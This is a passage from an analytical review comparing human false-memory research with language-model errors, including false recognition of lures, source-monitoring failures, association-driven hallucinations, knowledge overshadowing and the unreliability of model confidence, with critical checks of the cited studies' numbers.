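*The Price of Meaning* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports the same false-alarm rate from the same embedding model at a different threshold, 0.864. The thresholds probably differ because the two papers calculate similarity differently. The later paper compares each test word with the average of the list's vectors. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each word, so a related word tends to be closer to the average than to most of the individual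 words. In the earlier paper, studied words have a similarity of 1.000, which suggests that the program compared each test word with the stored words one at a time and matched each studied word to its own copy. The two methods needn't have produced the same false-alarm rate, so the agreement looks like a coincidence.

How to interpret the 58.3% depends on the hit rate. If studied words are compared with their own copies, the program accepts all of them at any threshold below 1. The four lures reported in the earlier paper scored between 0.819 and 0.835, so a threshold of 0.90 would have accepted every studied word and rejected all four. On that method, the false alarms come from the choice of a low threshold, because the vectors do separate studied words from these lures. When the program compares words with an average instead, studied words no longer match exactly, and the hit rate can fall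 below 100%. *The Price of Meaning* shows this hit rate only in a chart.

Ray Barman and colleagues compare their 58.3% with a human rate of about 55%, but that is how often students *recalled* the lures in the second experiment of 1995. On the recognition test, which is closer to what the program does, the students accepted 72% or 81% of the lures, depending on whether they had recalled the list first. The program's rate also depends on the embedding model. A smaller one, MiniLM, accepted only 5 of the 24 lures in a version of the test that linked similar words in a network. The experiments with the program show that lures lie closer to their lists than unrelated words do, as one would expect of words chosen for their association with the list, but not that the program makes the error at the human rate.

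### The lure theorem

*The Price of Meaning* also contains a proof that, under certain conditions, a program that accepts the studied words must accept the lure too. Suppose the program gives each word x the score

f(x) = w · v(x)

where v(x) is the word's vector and w is a scoring vector, such as the average direction of the list. The program accepts x if f(x) is at least τ, the threshold. The theorem makes two assumptions about the list. Every studied word x_i clears the threshold by a margin of at least m, so f(x_i) ≥ τ + m. The lure c also lies within a distance δ of some weighted average of the studied words:

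v(c) = Σ a_i v(x_i) + e, with ‖e‖ ≤ δ

The weights a_i are zero or positive and add up to 1, and e is whatever the average leaves over. Scoring both sides gives

f(c) = Σ a_i f(x_i) + w · e ≥ τ + m − ‖w‖δ

The sum is at least τ + m because it is a weighted average of numbers that are all at least that large. The remaining term is at least −‖w‖δ because the absolute value of w · e is at most the product of the two lengths. If w has a length of at most 1, the lure scores at least τ + m − δ, so the program accepts it whenever δ is smaller than m. The published proof relies on this limit on the length of w without stating it.

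Suppose the threshold is 0.70, m is 0.08 and δ is 0.05. Every studied word scores at least 0.78, and so any weighted average of their scores is also at least 0.78. The lure can score at most 0.05 below that average, so it scores at least 0.73 and the program accepts it. If w had a length of 2, the lure could score up to 0.10 below the average, or as low as 0.68, and the program might reject it.

Ray Barman and colleagues conclude that no adjustment of the threshold can eliminate this error when δ is below the margin, which is more than the proof shows. If the lure in the example scores exactly 0.73, raising the threshold to 0.75 rejects it and still accepts every studied word. This is consistent with the theorem, because the higher threshold reduces the margin to 0.03, which is less than δ. For the theorem to show that every threshold accepting all the studied words also accepts the lure,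 δ must be zero, meaning that the lure lies exactly on a weighted average of those words.

It is also doubtful that the theorem covers the lists in the experiment. Ray Barman and colleagues report that δ was smaller than m for all 24 lures. If so, the program should have accepted all 24, but it accepted only 14. The similarities in their earlier paper also give reason for doubt. If 0.821 is the highest similarity between "sleep" and any word on its list, and all the vectors have a length of 1, then "sleep" is at least 1 − 0.821 = 0.179 away from every weighted average of those words. A cosine can't be greater than 1, so no word can exceed a threshold of 0.864 by more than 0.136. The distance is then larger than any possible margin, so the theorem doesn't apply.

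The group also tested a program that ranked stored text by matching keywords. It accepted no lures, but its search results agreed with those of similarity search for only 15.5% of queries. They describe this as the trade-off for avoiding the error. However, a program can store the exact words beside the vectors, search by meaning and then check for an exact match. The paper allows for this and treats the exact record as an addition outside the theorem.

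### A similarity model fitted to people's answers

Ham and Jenkins (2023), in *A Computational Model of Lexical False Memory*, estimated how far similarity spreads, and where the threshold lies, from the answers people gave. Their model, Lexical Target Confusability Competition (Lexical TCC), uses an older embedding method that gives each word a position in a space of 300 dimensions. Each studied word adds activation to the space around it, and the activation of a test word at position x is the total:

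f(x) = Σ exp(−p‖x − x_i‖²)

The sum runs over the studied words, and p is a precision parameter. A low p lets activation spread further. Random noise with a standard deviation of ε then affects the decision, so the chance of answering "old" is

P(old) = 1 − Φ((τ − f(x)) / ε)

This is a global matching model like MINERVA2, but it turns distance into similarity differently. An invented example shows the effect of p. Suppose a list has ten words, each at a squared distance of 8 from the others and 6 from the lure. With p = 0.30, a studied word has a total activation of 1.82 and the lure 1.65. With p = 0.20, the totals are 2.82 and 3.01. The lure can be more familiar than a studied word because it is moderately close to all ten words, even though it matches none of them exactly.

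Ham and Jenkins fitted p, τ and ε to each of 107 people, who had seen ten words from each of 12 lists, at one second per word, and then judged 72 words, including the 12 lures. The fitted model reproduced the order of the results, with lures accepted more often than other unstudied words. But it underestimated how often people accepted lures and overestimated how often they accepted the other unstudied words.

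Ham and Jenkins suggest that the fitting procedure or the embeddings may be to blame, since the model can produce a large effect if p is low enough. Alternatively, people may accept lures for some reason that closeness in this space doesn't capture, such as having thought of the word while studying the list. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because Ham and Jenkins compared the model only with simpler versions of itself with one parameter fixed.

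People with a higher estimated precision, p, tended to accept fewer lures relative to studied words, with a correlation of −0.35. The threshold correlated −0.85 with how often people answered "old" overall, but that is nearly true by definition. Ham and Jenkins argue that one process of generalising from studied words could replace separate verbatim and gist traces. However, their participants answered only the ordinary old-or-new question, and conjoint recognition would be a harder test of this claim.

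### Word lists in a prompt

When the list is in the prompt, a language model can find the individual words in it as well as compare a word with an average. Ray Barman and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, one list at a time and asked whether the lure was in it. The model always answered "no". They report that the lures were as close to the studied words inside the model as the theory predicts, and infer that the model overrides this closeness by checking the list.

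de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, set a harder task. The first message contained 12 lists, and the next 168 messages each asked about one word. The model had to answer "Z" if the word had been on a list and "M" if it hadn't. Because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, they repeated the test with 30 versions of the prompt.

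*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* describes a test with 120 words from eight lists, sometimes with arithmetic problems between the list and the questions. GPT-4.1 recognised every studied word, with or without the arithmetic.

| Study | Words in the prompt | Model | Lures accepted | Other new words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Barman and colleagues | One list of 15 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | – |
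| de Langis and colleagues | 12 lists | Gemma2-9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| | | Llama3.1-8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| | | Qwen2-7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| | | Llama3.1-70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| | | Gemma2-27B and Qwen2-72B | 0% | 0% |
| *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* | Eight lists, 120 words | GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| | | Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B | 0% | – |

Qwen2-7B accepted the most lures, but it accepted unrelated new words just as often, so association doesn't explain its errors. Gemma2-9B is the clearest case of associative error, because it accepted a fifth of the lures and no unrelated words.

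GPT-4.1 falls in between. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* describes its result as highly consistent with the human effect, but the gap between 11.4% and 5.3% corresponds to a critical-lure d′ of only about 0.4, compared with about 1.6 for the students in 1995 who did arithmetic after a list. If the test contained one lure for each of the eight lists, 11.4% is roughly one lure per test, so a single unusual word could account for most of that rate.

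The results for size also conflict. In de Langis and colleagues' test, the larger model of each pair made fewer errors, but in the other test the two small models made none and GPT-4.1 made some. The prompts may explain part of this. The test of the small models used one prompt and one run, so it could have missed errors that other wordings would have produced. De Langis and colleagues found that changing the wording could even change which of two models did better across their set of tasks.

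The amount of text and the form of the answer may matter too. Checking one list of 15 words and answering "no" is easier than searching 12 lists and remembering which letter means "new". None of these studies varied the number of lists while keeping the model and the prompt the same, so they can't show how much each difference contributed. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have different rates.

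Another experiment in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* shows that a model can answer wrongly even with the studied material in its prompt. GPT-4.1 received 980 pairs of invented names for objects and places, then judged those pairs along with 980 new ones made by recombining the same names. It accepted 16.9% of the new combinations when each name had appeared in one pair, and 52.5% when each had appeared in 20. It recognised at least 97% of the studied pairs in both cases.

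The figure for 20 pairs needs some caution because the design used 20 objects and 20 places at that level, which make only 400 combinations, and the model had studied 400 pairs. It isn't clear where the new combinations came from. But false alarms also rose during the test as the conversation grew longer, from 12.7% among the earliest questions to 64.9% among the latest. The studied pairs were still in the prompt, so the model failed to use information it had. The names were invented, so the errors can't come from associations learned in training.

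### A model with part of its memory removed

Hybrid language models store what they have read in two forms, so researchers can remove the exact record of a list after the model has read it. That exact record is the key-value cache, which holds separate entries for every token. An operation called attention compares the current token with all the entries and draws most on those that match. The second form is a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates with each new token, so traces of many words are mixed together.

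Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, had models read a list of words, then erased one of these stores before the models processed a question about the list. For example, the list might contain "bed", "rest", "pillow" and "dream", and the question would ask whether the exact word "sleep" had been in it. Each of three rounds used 100 lists of words associated with a missing word (the lure), 100 lists unrelated to the tested word, and 100 lists that contained it. The lists came from Roediger and McDermott's norms, which have far fewer than 100 lures, so many of the lists must have shared a lure.

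| Model | What remained of the list | Lures accepted | Unrelated words accepted | Listed words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Both stores | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| | Recurrent state | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| | Key-value cache | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Recurrent state | 89% | 1% | 93% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | Recurrent state | 45% | 0% | 72% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | Recurrent state | 99% | 18% | 99% |
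| | Key-value cache | 60% | 56% | 100% |

All four models rejected every lure when they had both stores. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B could still tell listed words from unrelated ones (d′ of about 3.3), but it was much worse at telling listed words from lures (d′ of 0.9). People show the same pattern, and a general tendency to say "yes" wouldn't produce it.

Falcon-H1-7B tended to answer "yes" too often. With only the key-value cache, it accepted 56% of unrelated words, nearly as many as lures. With only the recurrent state, it accepted far more lures than unrelated words, but Afendulev and colleagues advise caution about this model because of its tendency to answer "yes".

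Larger models gave less clear results in a single round of testing. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-27B accepted 29% of lures but just 48% of the words that were on the list. With only the key-value cache, it also accepted 29% of lures. Falcon-H1-34B was closer to the smaller models, accepting 72% of lures and no unrelated words with only the recurrent state. The recurrent state therefore leads to associative errors in all six models, but the key-value cache alone doesn't always prevent them.

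In another task, looking up an entry in a short dictionary, the four smaller models never succeeded from the recurrent state alone, while Qwen3.5-4B succeeded 89% of the time from the key-value cache. If the text had contained an instruction to answer in a particular language, the model followed it 70% of the time with only the recurrent state and 1% of the time with only the cache.

Training never includes an erased store, so a hybrid model's errors may come from the mismatch between its two stores rather than from what the recurrent state contains. The controls partly answer this objection, since a model whose judgements were merely disrupted should not accept 98% of listed words and reject 90% of unrelated ones.

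Afendulev and colleagues also tried a less artificial intervention, combining the key-value cache from one text with the recurrent state from another so that neither store was empty. In at least 99% of cases, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B gave the fact from the first text in the language requested by the second. They tried this only with dictionaries and languages. A comparable test for false recognition would combine the recurrent state from the "sleep" list with the cache from an unrelated list and then ask about "sleep". Until someone runs that test, the objection has some force for the word lists.

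The experiment is close to the test that fuzzy-trace theory would require of a machine. The model accepted lures when the more exact record was erased and could reject them when it was kept. But the two stores don't correspond neatly to verbatim and gist traces, because the key-value cache holds information about meaning as well as wording, and the recurrent state carries instructions. Most importantly, the complete models made none of these errors. The experiment therefore shows that a blended summary can produce the human pattern, but not that hybrid models make this mistake in ordinary use.

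### Recombined words

Afendulev and colleagues also tested for memory-conjunction errors. For example, they gave models a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight" and asked whether it had contained "sunlight". With both stores, the four smaller models accepted such words at most 2% of the time. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of them.

The model accepted 18% of the compounds when only their first part had appeared in the list, 5% when only their second part had, and 10% when neither had. If the effects of the two parts simply added up, the rate with both present would be about 13%. The actual rate was higher, which suggests that the combination itself made the model more likely to accept the word. Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-3B showed the same pattern at lower rates.

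This evidence is weaker than the evidence for associative errors. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted just 53% of the compounds that had been in the list, and Qwen3.5-9B accepted 27%. Falcon-H1-7B accepted 75% of the recombined words but also 68% of unrelated ones. Qwen3.5-27B accepted about half of the new compounds whether the list had contained both parts or only one.

Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the recurrent state keeps the parts of words but not which parts belonged together. The results for three of the smaller models fit this conclusion, but they also fit global matching, as people's conjunction errors do. On either explanation, the recurrent state seems to preserve more than the general meaning of a list.

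### Judging who supplied a word

Language models have a version of the source-monitoring problem because a conversation mixes the user's text with the model's own. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* reports experiments on six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In some trials, the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second. In others, it received only the first word and had to supply a second. It then had to state whether the second word came from outside or from itself, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

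When asked immediately, all the models correctly identified every word they had generated. They made more mistakes about words they had received, and the best predictor of those mistakes was whether the model had miscopied the word. The odds of a correct source judgement were about 47 times lower for miscopied words. For correctly copied words, estimated accuracy was above 90% for every model with a reliable estimate.

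Some of these mistakes may not be failures of source judgement. Suppose a model receives "cat" and "milk" but writes "cat" and "mouse". If it then attributes the second word to itself, it is right about "mouse". The researchers still count an error, because they score the answer as if it referred to "milk", the word the model should have copied.

But misreading doesn't explain all the wrong source judgements. Gemma3:12b made far fewer copying errors when the task was spread over several messages (10% instead of 63%), yet it judged the source correctly only 48% of the time. Even for words it had copied correctly, its accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

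In a second experiment, the models worked through a whole block of pairs before answering any source questions. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76% of the words they had received but only 38% of the words they had generated. They had become inclined to answer that a word came from outside, and people show a similar bias with material of this kind. Copying errors no longer explained the failures, since accuracy was only 79% even for words the models had received and copied correctly.

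Telling the models whether each answer was right brought accuracy to about 57% for both kinds of word. The rise for words they had generated mostly reflects a change in bias. Pooled d′ was about 0.4 without feedback and 0.3 with it, treating "outside" as the "old" response. Results differed greatly between models, and Gemma3:12b began to give systematically reversed answers after feedback.

The resemblance to people is limited because the earlier messages were still in the conversation after the delay. The models' poor scores show that they often didn't use this record, but not that they inferred the source from vividness or detail, as people are thought to do.

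Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy after the delay. When the source question came immediately, the models gave higher confidence ratings to correct answers than to wrong ones. In the delayed test, average confidence in right and wrong answers within the same run differed by only about 0.001 points on the six-point scale, because two small effects in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Ratings varied much more with which model gave them than with whether the answer was correct, so a 5 from one model could not be compared with a 5 from another.

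## Wrong answers that models give from association

In one question that tests whether models answer truthfully, researchers describe a photo artist and technology entrepreneur with an international upbringing, give his first name, Elon, and ask for his surname. The reference answer is Ganor, but the models tested in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) and *Truth Forest* (2023) answered "Musk". Both papers describe attempts to make models more truthful by adjusting their internal activity, but the models still answered "Musk" after the adjustment.

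The question never mentions Musk, so the name has to come from what the model learned in training, much as people supply "sleep" themselves. Musk fits most of the description, since he is a technology entrepreneur born in South Africa, and only "photo artist" clearly counts against him. Other questions produced similar errors. When one described a mystery novelist called Hillary who had studied art at Yale, LLaMA 2-Chat gave her surname as Clinton.

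Models don't always answer with the most famous name. In *REAL* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "I have no comment" to several questions about people called Elon, and it gave the novelist's surname as Riordan. A handful of examples can't show how often association causes such errors, or even that it caused these. Testing that requires a measure of association or control over the model's training data.

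### Finding the words that trigger an error

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, measured the association between part of a prompt and part of an answer. The part of the prompt can be any set of tokens in their original order, even if other words separate them. The measure compares how often the answer appears when the prompt contains those tokens with how often it appears overall:

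Ψ = log [P(answer given the tokens) / P(answer)]

Suppose "Elton John" appears in 1% of all outputs but in 20% of those where the prompt contains "Lion King". Then Ψ is log 20, or about 3.0. If the tokens make no difference, Ψ is 0.

In one example, Olmo-7B, a small model with public training data, had to name a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". A correct answer would be Elvis Crespo. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made "Elton John" more likely. Elton John wrote songs for the film, but the sentence gives no reason to think he is the singer.

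Sun and colleagues propose that the associations from different parts of a prompt add up, and that a model gives a wrong answer when that answer's total exceeds the right answer's. The sum is exact only if the parts act independently, which "Lion" and "Lion King" clearly don't. The researchers therefore offer it as an intuitive account of errors, not a proof.

To find what triggered a particular error, researchers made 512 variants of the prompt by replacing randomly chosen tokens with similar ones, such as "born" with "died". A search program then looked for the original tokens most strongly associated with the wrong answer. To test whether those tokens triggered the error, the researchers kept only them, filled the rest of the prompt with other text or random tokens, and counted how often the same error came back.

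When researchers kept half of the original tokens, the error returned 46.5% of the time in Llama-70B and 42.5% of the time in Olmo-7B. With the best alternative methods for finding influential words, it returned 19.8% and 27.5% of the time. In one error of this kind, GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, was asked to summarise a paper from its web address and instead described "Adam", a well-known 2014 paper. It still produced "Adam" when random tokens replaced everything in the request except fragments of the address.

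Because Olmo's training data is public, Sun and colleagues could also check where the associations came from. For each trigger, they calculated how many of the training documents that contained it also contained the wrong answer, as a share. This share correlated 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error. Backward associative strength predicts people's false recall of word lists about equally well. But Sun and colleagues' tasks ranged from importing code packages to naming US senators, and part of the correlation may come from differences between tasks.

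### Common facts that displace rarer ones

A correlation with training data could come from some other property of common phrases, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) controlled the training data themselves in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They use "knowledge overshadowing" to mean that a common fact displaces a rarer one that shares some of its wording. For example, a model asked to name a famous singer in North Korea may answer "Kim Jong Un", as if the word "singer" were missing.

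The researchers trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens. Each statement had tokens it shared with other statements, one or more distinctive tokens, and an answer. Among statements with the same shared tokens, one answer was common and the other rare. "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day" have this structure, with "Happy" as the shared part. The common fact overshadows the rare one if a model completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year".

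Zhang and colleagues measured the error relative to how well the model had learned the common fact:

R = (rate of common answer to rare prompts) / (rate of common answer to common prompts)

If a model gives the common answer to 90% of common prompts and 45% of rare ones, R is 0.5. When the ratio of common to rare statements was varied from 2:1 to 100:1, R rose with the logarithm of the ratio, so going from 2:1 to 20:1 raised R about as much as going from 10:1 to 100:1. R also rose when the distinctive part made up less of the prompt. In the singer example, that part is "singer", which is one token out of seven.

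Because the tokens were random, the common and rare statements weren't similar in meaning. Shared wording and unequal frequency were enough to produce the error, which is useful evidence about its cause. The law can't hold without limit, because the common answer can't appear more than 100% of the time. The training data were also only about 20 million tokens, which is tiny for a language model. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they further trained existing models of up to 13 billion parameters on invented facts. They also found that common facts tended to displace rarer ones in Olmo, which had learned from ordinary text. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, infer a similar pull towards frequently co-occurring words from measurements inside models of about a billion parameters or fewer.

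Models may also have high error rates on rare facts because they never learned those facts properly. The word "overshadowing" implies that the model did learn them. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to test whether the model can give the right answer at all.

### The wrong entity and the wrong source

Giving Musk's name instead of Ganor's is a different mistake from a source-monitoring error. In a source-monitoring error, a person attaches a real detail to the wrong occasion, as Tversky and Tuchin's students did when they said they had seen the 7-Up that they had only read about. In entity conflation, the model attaches a description to the wrong person. For instance, after the adjustment in *Truth Forest*, LLaMA 2-Chat described Bill Gates as a former mayor because the question was about a former mayor called Bill.

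The answer "Gates" is a claim only about the world, not about where the information came from. A student who says "I saw the 7-Up", by contrast, is making a claim about the past that the slides can disprove. "Gates" is closer to a memory-conjunction error such as "snowman", though even people who make that error claim to have seen the combination.

GPT-4o's answer about "Adam" got a source wrong in the everyday sense, because it named the wrong document. But pairing an address with the wrong paper is again a mistake about which two things belong together. Testing source monitoring in a model requires asking where something it has processed came from, such as whether the user or the model supplied a word.

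### Errors on questions that a model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors on questions that a model could answer correctly. They took general-knowledge questions from two large datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and had each model answer every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. The prompt began with three example questions and their answers. If all six answers matched the correct one, they counted the model as knowing the answer.

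They then put the same question in a different prompt. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, a badly spelled story introduces two students, Alice and Bob. Bob, the weaker student, needs only 50% to pass and will answer the questions. They counted a wrong answer as an error despite knowledge if the question had passed the first test.

Simhi and colleagues decided which errors were confident using the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Answers that mean the same thing, such as "Honolulu" and "Honolulu, Hawaii", go into one group, and the entropy is higher when the samples are spread over more groups. With the standard formula, it is 0 if every sample means the same thing and about 0.67 if 60% of samples say "Chicago" and 40%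 say "Honolulu".

To set the cut-off for "confident", the researchers took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and minimised the total of wrong answers above the cut-off and right answers below it. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above it, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure.

Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make the problem worse. In the basic version of Mistral-7B, about 20% of errors under the child prompt had a probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

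Confident errors also recurred across prompts. Of the questions that Llama got confidently wrong under either prompt, 27% were confidently wrong under both, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen sets of its errors, so they were unlikely to be just noise. However, the probability of the first token is a weak measure of confidence for some answers, because "pentagon" and "pentahedron", for example, may begin with the same token. Semantic entropy avoids this problem and also identified confident errors.

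A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the odd prompts caused the errors. It added ordinary requests for help and prompts that urged the model to be accurate, and these produced errors too. When the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The table gives the share of questions that each model got wrong after passing the knowledge test.

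| Model | TriviaQA, urged to be accurate | TriviaQA, Alice and Bob | Natural Questions, urged to be accurate | Natural Questions, Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3% | 6.2% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9% | 6.4% | 9.7% | 12.3% |

The story about Alice and Bob added at most 2.7 percentage points, so most of the errors don't depend on its spelling mistakes or its suggestion that a weak answer will do. But the new prompts contained only one example question, whereas the knowledge test had three. Removing two examples from the knowledge test without adding any instructions would show how much this mattered.

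Models probably passed the knowledge test only narrowly on some questions. A model with a 90% chance of answering correctly each time would get all five sampled answers right 59% of the time. A small change to the prompt could then lead it to a different answer. This would explain hesitant errors better than confident ones, since a confident error means that the new prompt made the wrong answer much more probable.

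In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues report that 9% to 43% of cases were confident errors. The overall risk is smaller than these percentages. For example, if a model errs on 5% of the questions it can answer, and a fifth of those errors are confident, it makes confident errors on 1% of the questions it can answer.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, methods that withhold an answer when confidence is low missed many of these errors, and the method based on agreement among samples did worst. *HACK* also tried steering, which shifts a model's internal activity towards the pattern typical of correct answers. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors on TriviaQA questions that the models could answer, compared with 5% to 7% on questions they had failed all six times. This difference supports separating the two kinds of error, although steering left most of both uncorrected. A detector trained on confident errors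 outperformed general methods by 1% to 5%.

These two studies tested only open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the steering tests used only models with 7 to 9 billion.

### Right and wrong answers in the same model

A model that can answer both "polar bear" and "Arctic fox" resembles people who retain a true detail alongside a false one. Researchers have to infer from people's behaviour that the true detail survived, but changing a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so whatever allowed the model to answer "polar bear" before is almost certainly still there when it answers "Arctic fox".

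This certainty comes from the design of the test, so it doesn't help settle whether misleading information overwrites human memories. To compare overwriting in models, researchers would need to train a model on false information and then test whether the original fact was recoverable.

The source of the wrong answer differs too. In a misinformation experiment, the experimenter supplies the yield sign or the 7-Up, but none of the prompts just described contains "Arctic fox". The false answer comes from the model's own associations, and the true information survives. In research on people, these two features usually occur separately.

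It is also unclear whether "polar bear" and "Arctic fox" are separate memories in any useful sense. A model gives every possible answer some probability, and different prompts change those probabilities. By contrast, some of Tversky and Tuchin's students accepted both brands during the same test. Asking a model about each animal separately, under the prompt that produced the error, would be a closer comparison.

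### Confabulation and semantic illusion

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, also classify errors by whether a model can give the right answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with up to 30 rewordings of each question, several sets of instructions and five decoding settings. They then sorted questions that the model had originally answered wrongly:

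- A semantic illusion is an error that at least one of these changes corrects.
- A confabulation is an error that none of them corrects, on a question where the model never expresses uncertainty.
- If the model never answers correctly but expresses uncertainty at least once, they label the question expressed uncertainty and don't count it as a hallucination.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from research on people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah's ark. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model can similarly follow associations in a question that conflict with facts it has learned. However, they measured whether rewording helped, not how strong the associations were.

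The labels changed sharply when one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know":

| Instructions used for labelling | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| One instruction allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

With the added instruction, most confabulations became expressed uncertainty, while semantic illusions hardly changed. Models may still express uncertainty about semantic illusions. The rules put a question in that category as soon as the model answers it correctly once, however often it says "I don't know" at other times. Adding an instruction can therefore never reduce the number of semantic illusions.

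One correct answer is also a much weaker sign of knowledge than the six correct answers out of six that Simhi and colleagues required. For a typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only about 17% of the rewordings correctly, and Llama about 13%. Some of those correct answers could have been lucky guesses. The category probably includes both facts that a model has learned well and facts that it has barely learned.

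The distinction between semantic illusions and confabulations still predicted which errors could be corrected. Seven methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but no more than 4% of the confabulations. The methods used only the original question, so the way the errors were labeled didn't guarantee this result.

The methods also missed half of the confabulations that remained when "I don't know" was allowed, compared with 36% of semantic illusions. Those confabulations made up only 4% of the wrong answers, and the methods differed greatly in how many they missed. But users get the least warning of these errors, because the model gives a definite answer even when told it can say "I don't know".

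### When the usual meaning is wrong

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tests a situation where a strong association is almost bound to mislead. For example, a contract might define "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit, while another clause requires a distributor to report any misuse of the Trademarks. When asked whether the distributor has to report misuse of a similar name that isn't on the list, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra answered incorrectly when it was given only the reporting clause and correctly when it was also given the definition.

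For a more controlled test, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms were common words with new meanings, some were common words with their usual meanings, and some were invented words. Models answered multiple-choice questions without seeing the definitions.

| Type of word | Errors by DeepSeek V4 Flash | Errors by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44% | 37% |
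| Invented word | 25% | 13% |
| Ordinary word with its usual meaning | 15% | 4% |

The models lacked the definitions of both the redefined and the invented words, so missing information alone doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of word. The familiar meaning of a redefined word probably led the models to a wrong answer.

DeepSeek V4 Flash often repeated its errors. It first got 229 of 761 questions wrong, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further samples. Taking the majority answer would have left 142 of the 229 errors uncorrected. The table shows how well different signals ranked wrong answers above right ones.

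| Model | Signal | Questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Disagreement among ten samples | All types of word | 0.62 |
| | | Redefined common words | 0.56 |
| | Low stated confidence | All types of word | 0.62 |
| | | Redefined common words | 0.46 |
| Jev | Low confidence score | All types, no definition | 0.64 |
| | | All types, with an explanation | 0.82 |

For redefined words, DeepSeek's stated confidence was slightly worse than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. DeSoto's students showed a stronger tendency to be more confident when they were wrong about related lures (AUROC about 0.40). In both cases, the wrong answer fits what the person or model has learned, so a feeling or score based on that fit doesn't help detect the error.

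The comparison is limited because DeSoto's students had heard the list, whereas the models never saw the definition. A passage may contain no clue that a word has a special meaning, and a careful human reader could be just as confident in the usual meaning. An AUROC near 0.5 may therefore result more from what the passage leaves out than from a failure to monitor an answer.

Models also drafted most of the questions and answer keys. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions, chosen to include many doubtful cases, and found 14 invalid or poorly supported by their source. Removing those 14 hardly changed the results that Wu and Xiao rechecked, but most of the answer keys remain unreviewed.

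When a model isn't asked how confident it is, its wording is also a weak signal of whether its answer is right. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete and an incomplete form. One incomplete question, "Of which tribe was this chief?", left out the name Geronimo. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for complete questions.

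About 75% of the wrong answers and 89% of the right ones contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might", so the absence of a hedge gave little information about whether an answer was right (AUROC 0.56). The models hedged wrong answers about as often when the question was incomplete as when it was complete. The two raters often disagreed at first about what counted as hedging, and agreed only after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again.

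### Where confidence works

Confidence should detect errors better when no wrong answer is much more likely than the others. If a model has learned little about a person, several surnames may have similar probabilities, and its samples will vary. Sun and colleagues distinguish this case from one in which a strong association makes the model give the same wrong answer repeatedly, which resembles the distinction between unassociated and associated hallucinations. Semantic entropy can detect the first kind of error because the sampled answers differ in meaning, but it will tend to miss the second.

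Even in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, which looked for confident errors, correct answers generally had higher confidence than wrong ones, and 60% to 90% of the errors were below the threshold. Simhi and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models made fewer errors when they withheld low-confidence answers, with little loss of correct ones. In their data, however, many correct answers had low confidence, so a stricter threshold would also withhold correct answers.

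Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, reports a confidence score with each answer. With an explanation of the term, its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.87 on questions about contracts, and by a similar amount on the invented vocabularies. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the improvement doesn't come only from better judgement about the same errors. Good calibration can also fail to carry over from one version of a model to another. The Mistral results and earlier research suggest that training a model to follow instructions can make its probabilities less reliable.

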